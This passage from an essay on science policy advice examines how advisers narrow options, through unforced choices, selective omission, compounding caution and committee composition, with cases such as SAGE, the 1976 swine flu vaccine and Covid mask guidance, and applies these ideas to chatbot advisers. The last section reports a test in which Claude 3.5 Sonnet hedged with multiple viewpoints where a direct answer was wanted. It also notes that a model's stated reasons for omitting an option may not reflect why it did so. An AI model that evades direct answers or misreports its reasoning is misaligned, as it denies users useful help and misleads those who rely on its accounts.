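The two conflict as soon as someone asks whether the evidence is good enough to act on, because the answer depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. In early 2020, US health officials didn't know how well masks would slow Covid-19. Understating the benefit might lead more people to catch the disease, while overstating it could lead the public to buy up masks that hospitals needed. The officials made this trade-off themselves, telling Americans that masks didn't protect them and asking them not to buy any,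 without mentioning the uncertainty. They reversed the advice in April, but the new advice didn't gain lasting acceptance.

Pamuk argues that reporting only well-supported findings does not make an adviser neutral, because an unlikely outcome can matter a great deal to someone with a lot at stake. Suppose a committee adopts what looks like a scientific standard and leaves out any outcome with less than a 5 percent chance. It will report a 50 percent chance of losing $100 million, an expected loss of $50 million. It will omit a larger risk, a 2 percent chance of losing $10 billion, which is an expected loss of $200 million.

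Another way to stay neutral is to hedge every claim until nobody could reasonably dispute it. Frisch (2020), in *Uncertainties, Values, and Climate Targets*, objects that scientists who do this are shifting responsibility to others when they ought to offer their judgment.

Neutral vocabulary has a similar drawback. Lackey wanted scientists to write "change" instead of "degradation", but Pamuk points out that a bare description of chemical changes in an acidified lake wouldn't tell a layperson whether they were good or bad. Scientists can often avoid this problem by naming the standard, as in "degraded for salmon", so "paradox" is too strong a word for the conflict. But somebody still has to choose to report on salmon.

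Pamuk groups honest brokers with issue advocates because both give up some neutrality to be useful. If she is right, an honest broker is better than an advocate at widening the range of options, but can't claim to have no values in the matter.

### Choices that evidence leaves open

In the 2026 paper *Science-Based Policymaking*, the philosopher Faik Kurtulmuş calls such decisions "epistemically unforced choices". The evidence doesn't settle them, but scientists have to make them to produce any advice. They include what to study, how to measure it, how certain to be before reporting a result, and which results to present to a minister.

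Advisers can use these choices to steer a decision without stating anything false. In one of Kurtulmuş's examples, a city is choosing between parks and bike lanes to improve public health. They would improve health equally, but parks would do more for the economy and bike lanes more for the environment. The city government knows neither fact. Its advisers prefer bike lanes, so they report the environmental benefits and leave out the economic ones. The option list is complete and every figure is correct, but the city chooses bike lanes because it hasn't heard about the economic benefits. Kurtulmuş calls this "selective preservation of ignorance", and Montgomery's doctor did much the same.

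Small, well-meant choices can also add up. Suppose a coastal city wants to be moderately cautious about sea-level rise. Climate scientists estimate a 15 percent chance of damage, but report 18 percent to be on the safe side. Economists estimate the damage at $125 million and report $150 million for the same reason. The expected loss becomes

0.18 × $150 million = $27 million, instead of 0.15 × $125 million = $18.75 million.

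Each group added 20 percent, but the city gets a figure 44 percent too high. Screening can compound in the same way. If three offices in a row each drop a fifth of the options they receive, only about half reach the minister (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), though no office thinks it has removed much.

Kurtulmuş concludes that someone has to check the whole body of advice, since a fault in one document may not matter if another makes up for it. Report 9 left out the effects of lockdown on the economy, education and mental health. How much harm this did depends on whether ministers relied on Report 9 alone or had good estimates of those effects from elsewhere.

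Governments may also want narrow advice. A minister who claims to be "following the science" can avoid blame for an unpopular policy, and a government that picks its own experts and questions can make its preferred policy look like the scientific one.

### What Pielke's reviewers objected to

In her *American Scientist* review, Jasanoff argues that offering more options does not always serve the public. In 1984 Britain's Warnock Commission set a 14-day limit on human embryo research, which the state would regulate up to that point. She thinks the limit served both science and the public because it took a paralysing moral conflict out of politics. Her example is a good reason not to assume that a longer list is better, but it supports narrowing the options only when it is done openly, since the commission argued for its limit in a public report.

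She would rather experts act as honest brokers of scientific alternatives and disclose how limited and uncertain their information is. This would have improved the American advice on masks. It would have helped less in Marion, where the Corps could have disclosed every uncertainty about the reservoir without mentioning the pipeline.

Bruce Smith questions whether an honest broker can exist. In *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a 2008 review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he calls an adviser with no interests, agenda or prior values "a unicorn". At a conference in 2003, he asked the Republican and Democratic staff directors of a congressional science committee whom they would consult most often for scientific advice. Both said their favourite lobbyist. They explained that lobbyists know the subject, answer quickly, present both sides fairly and would ruin their reputations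 by giving bad information.

Two people's answers are weak evidence, but their reason is plausible, though limited. Lobbyists can lose their reputation by misstating a fact or hiding the other side's case, but probably not by failing to mention an option that neither side wants.

### How neutral can a list be?

Some lists can still be less slanted than others. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) applies his idea to AI systems. Pamuk also accepts that advisers can be more or less neutral. If a decision maker wants to spend about 100 and her adviser offers 70, 128 and 200, adding 100 makes the list fairer, and we can see this without knowing what a perfectly neutral list would look like.

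It isn't always clear which of two lists is more neutral. One list of rent policies may suit tenants and another landlords. The answer also depends on whether the adviser wants the procedure, the aims or the effects to be neutral. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites John Rawls's distinction between these three, and his view that neutral effects are impossible. Any list will help some policies more than others, but an adviser can still follow a procedure that wasn't designed to help a particular policy, such as listing every option that at least two departments propose.

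Pielke himself answers that a committee can widen a list in ways that one person can't, but much depends on who belongs to it. Roussos reports that SAGE consisted almost entirely of epidemiologists, medical professionals and biomedical scientists in 2020 and 2021, so its early discussions were about physical health. Pamuk adds that nobody can choose a balanced committee without knowing which perspectives a problem involves, which is partly what the committee is supposed to find out.

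The philosopher Stephen John would therefore use several panels, each advising from its own field and values. In 2021 the UK's vaccine committee advised against vaccinating adolescents against Covid-19. It had weighed the direct medical benefits to them, but not whether vaccination might reduce their time in isolation or make them less likely to spread the virus. Ministers rejected the advice, and John thinks they were justified.

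Bschir and Lohse (2025), in *On Elephants and Octopuses*, prefer one mixed panel, whose members question each other's assumptions, to separate panels. The mixed panel would then give ministers at least two options and state the priorities behind each, such as individual health or the social cost of a long lockdown. Ministers would find this easier to use, and the panel's members are more likely to notice that they have been answering the wrong question. But they can also agree to drop an option before anyone outside hears of it, which is less likely with separate panels.

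Experts would keep some power over the choice under either arrangement. Bschir and Lohse cite Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown's argument that scientific work involves too many technical judgments for scientists to hand them all to politicians. Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), who want assessments to inform policy without prescribing it, argue that experts make value judgments even when they recommend only the means to a goal.

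The strongest reply to the critics is that people can challenge a screening rule once an adviser has stated it. Highway officials near Alexandria wrote down how much traffic a new bridge had to carry, so a judge could see that the ten-lane design fell short by only 2 percent. Advisers can't state a rule they don't know they are using, and Pamuk warns that scientists may not recognise their own value judgments. Even then, a written record helps. SAGE's members may have thought "draconian" was just a description, but Roussos could find it in the minutes and object.

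### Advisers who take sides openly

If nobody can be fully neutral, advisers could stop claiming to be. Dotson (2022), in *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, revives the political scientist Charles Lindblom's idea of a "thoughtful partisan", who openly serves some interests and not others, is honest with the data and looks for solutions that opponents could accept. Lindblom thought that no analyst has the time, information or detachment to work out what the public interest requires.

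A partisan of this kind may add options to the list. Companies in Massachusetts pay fees for using toxic chemicals, which can give them a reason to hide what they use or switch to something just as harmful but less well known. The state's Toxics Use Reduction Institute openly wants industry to use fewer toxic chemicals, and it helps companies find safer ones they can afford without first having to prove that a chemical is dangerous enough to ban. This gives companies and regulators an option between banning a chemical and leaving its use unchanged.

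Open advocacy removes the false claim of neutrality. But it works well only if the advocates have comparable resources and every serious option has someone to speak for it. Obama's review of Afghanistan met neither condition. Options that would help many people a little, or people who can't afford an advocate, will often have nobody to speak for them, so someone still has to look for those options.

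### When time is short

A long list takes time to write and to read. In Pielke's tornado example, a man who explained six ways of getting to the basement would be a menace. An extra option is worth studying if

chance that it is the best option × how much better it would be > cost of the delay.

If there is a 10 percent chance that another option would save 500 more lives, it is worth studying as long as the delay causes fewer than 50 deaths. In a fast-moving epidemic, that might allow only a very short delay. But this limit applies to studying an option, and naming one takes almost no time.

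Pamuk thinks emergencies need more scrutiny, because the evidence is poor and a consensus is more likely to reflect a wish to appear united. In early 1976 a soldier died in a small outbreak of swine flu at Fort Dix, New Jersey. The government's advisory committee on immunization first recommended making a vaccine but not giving it to anyone. The director of the Centers for Disease Control wanted to immunize the whole country, so he phoned the members to find out whether they would oppose it. They all went along, and President Ford accepted the plan.

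By the end of the year, 40 million Americans had received the vaccine. The pandemic never came, and researchers linked the vaccine to a rare nerve disease. Several committee members later admitted they had thought a pandemic unlikely, but policy makers never heard their doubts.

Immunizing people wasn't obviously foolish, since waiting could have led to many deaths if the pandemic had arrived. The fault was in how the advice reached the president. It would have taken only one line to list the option of making the vaccine and waiting, and another to say that several members thought a pandemic unlikely.

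### Testing the remedies

Rival advisers help most when someone is holding an option back, as Cartwright did in 2009. During the pandemic, British scientists set up Independent SAGE, a public rival to SAGE that streamed some of its meetings and published all its advice. Pamuk credits it with giving opposition parties scientific material and pushing the official group to share its evidence more readily. But its founders were responding to earlier failures, so it came too late for early March 2020. A rival needs to exist before the emergency and have its own modellers or planners. Kurtulmuş considers having two official bodies but worries that the public would then have to judge which one the government should have believed.

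Written reasons for rejected options help when an adviser has considered an option and dropped it, but not when nobody has thought of it. The FAA's short note on Fort Wayne gave the airport's neighbours something to challenge. A note in March 2020 that read "lockdown: not studied in detail, politically unlikely" would have let ministers correct the guess at once.

Requiring lists to cover certain topics can prevent some of those gaps. American law, for example, requires every list to include "no action". Kurtulmuş suggests requiring advisers on pandemic measures to report the non-health costs and the effects on different social groups. He would treat this as a minimum, since nobody can predict every cost that will matter.

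Recorded dissent would have suited the swine flu committee. Pamuk wants committees to publish dissenting opinions, as the US Supreme Court does, and to include a defence of the rejected alternative. Politicians might pick whichever opinion they prefer, and she admits there is little evidence either way, because few committees have tried it. The practice also requires someone on the committee to disagree. If the British modellers all guessed that lockdown was politically impossible, none of them would have written a dissent.

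Publishing a draft lets outsiders object to it. In 2020 the same American committee on immunization proposed giving Covid-19 vaccines to essential workers before older people, partly because a larger share of the workers belonged to minorities. It called the resulting difference in deaths "minimal". Its meetings and reasoning were public, and critics pointed out that the difference came to thousands of lives. The committee then moved people over 75 up the list.

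Disclosing preferences helped least. Everyone knew what the Oregon boards and the generals wanted. Patients whose surgeons admitted a bias towards surgery were more likely to have an operation. Disclosure can give people a reason to look for other options, but it doesn't identify those options.

Asking for what is missing takes little effort, and the wording of the question matters. Obama's question about Congress refusing to pay and Boehlert's about saving Hubble with money from other science both changed a constraint, so the advisers had to work out a new answer instead of defending the old one. A patient could ask what a doctor who disagreed would recommend.

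None of these remedies would have done much for Oregon's voters, who needed more power over the ballot or a better fallback outcome.

### When one model advises millions

A popular chatbot's blind spot affects many more people than one doctor's. Suppose ten cities want to lower rents, and any adviser has a 30 percent chance of overlooking limits on holiday lets. If the cities use separate advisers whose mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss the option is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. A city that missed it could also copy a neighbour that didn't. If they all use one model that either always mentions the option or never does, the chance that all ten miss it is 30 percent. Real chatbots fall between these two cases, because their answers vary with the wording of the question and with chance.

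Pamuk writes that advice would be straightforward if a single adviser served a single decision maker who could explain her values and goals. In this respect, a chatbot advising a private user has an easier job than a committee, because it can come close to that situation. It can ask a tenant, for example, what matters most to her before listing the options. The problem returns when the user is an official acting for a whole city, because the residents disagree.

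Developers can also make a model too careful to be useful. When Fisher, Appel and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, among other models, it answered 69 percent of their questions about universal human rights by setting out several viewpoints, although the researchers wanted a direct answer.

Asking for what is missing is the remedy that works best with chatbots. An official can ask a chatbot what it left out, then change the constraints, such as no money, results within a year, or no new laws. A chatbot has no career or department to protect, so she won't have to fight for an answer as Obama did. But she does have to think of asking, unless developers train the model to offer more options without being asked.

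Consulting rival advisers works less well with AI systems than with human experts. Fisher, Appel and colleagues hope that users could get a balanced picture from many AI systems with different, openly stated biases, but they note that most current models lean the same way. The models probably share many gaps too, so consulting several would help only partly, as it did in the test by Poole-Dayan and colleagues.

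A chatbot will also give reasons for rejecting an option if asked. These are useful as claims to check, such as "the city has no power to tax land". But the model produces them after the fact, and they may be unrelated to why it left the option out.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues propose disclosing a model's political leanings through a "political nutrition label" that would cover several scales and have separate versions for different countries. The label's figures would depend on the test used, as Barmettler showed by comparing a questionnaire with real referendums. He also designed the referendum test with three levels of detail, from a summary paragraph to the full official text with arguments on both sides, to see whether context mattered. Someone auditing a model for missing options could also vary the level of detail in the questions.

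Auditors can also repeat a question, which they could never do with a human committee. Nobody can rerun SAGE's meetings of February 2020, but a researcher can ask a model the same thing a hundred times before anyone relies on it. If an option appears in a share *p* of the answers, and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An option that appears in one answer out of five has an 89 percent chance of appearing at least once in ten tries. Keeping such rare options on the final list alongside the common ones is the closest a single model comes to recorded dissent. But if an option has no chance of appearing, repeating the question won't help, and the researcher will need someone who already knows about it, as Marion's landowners did.
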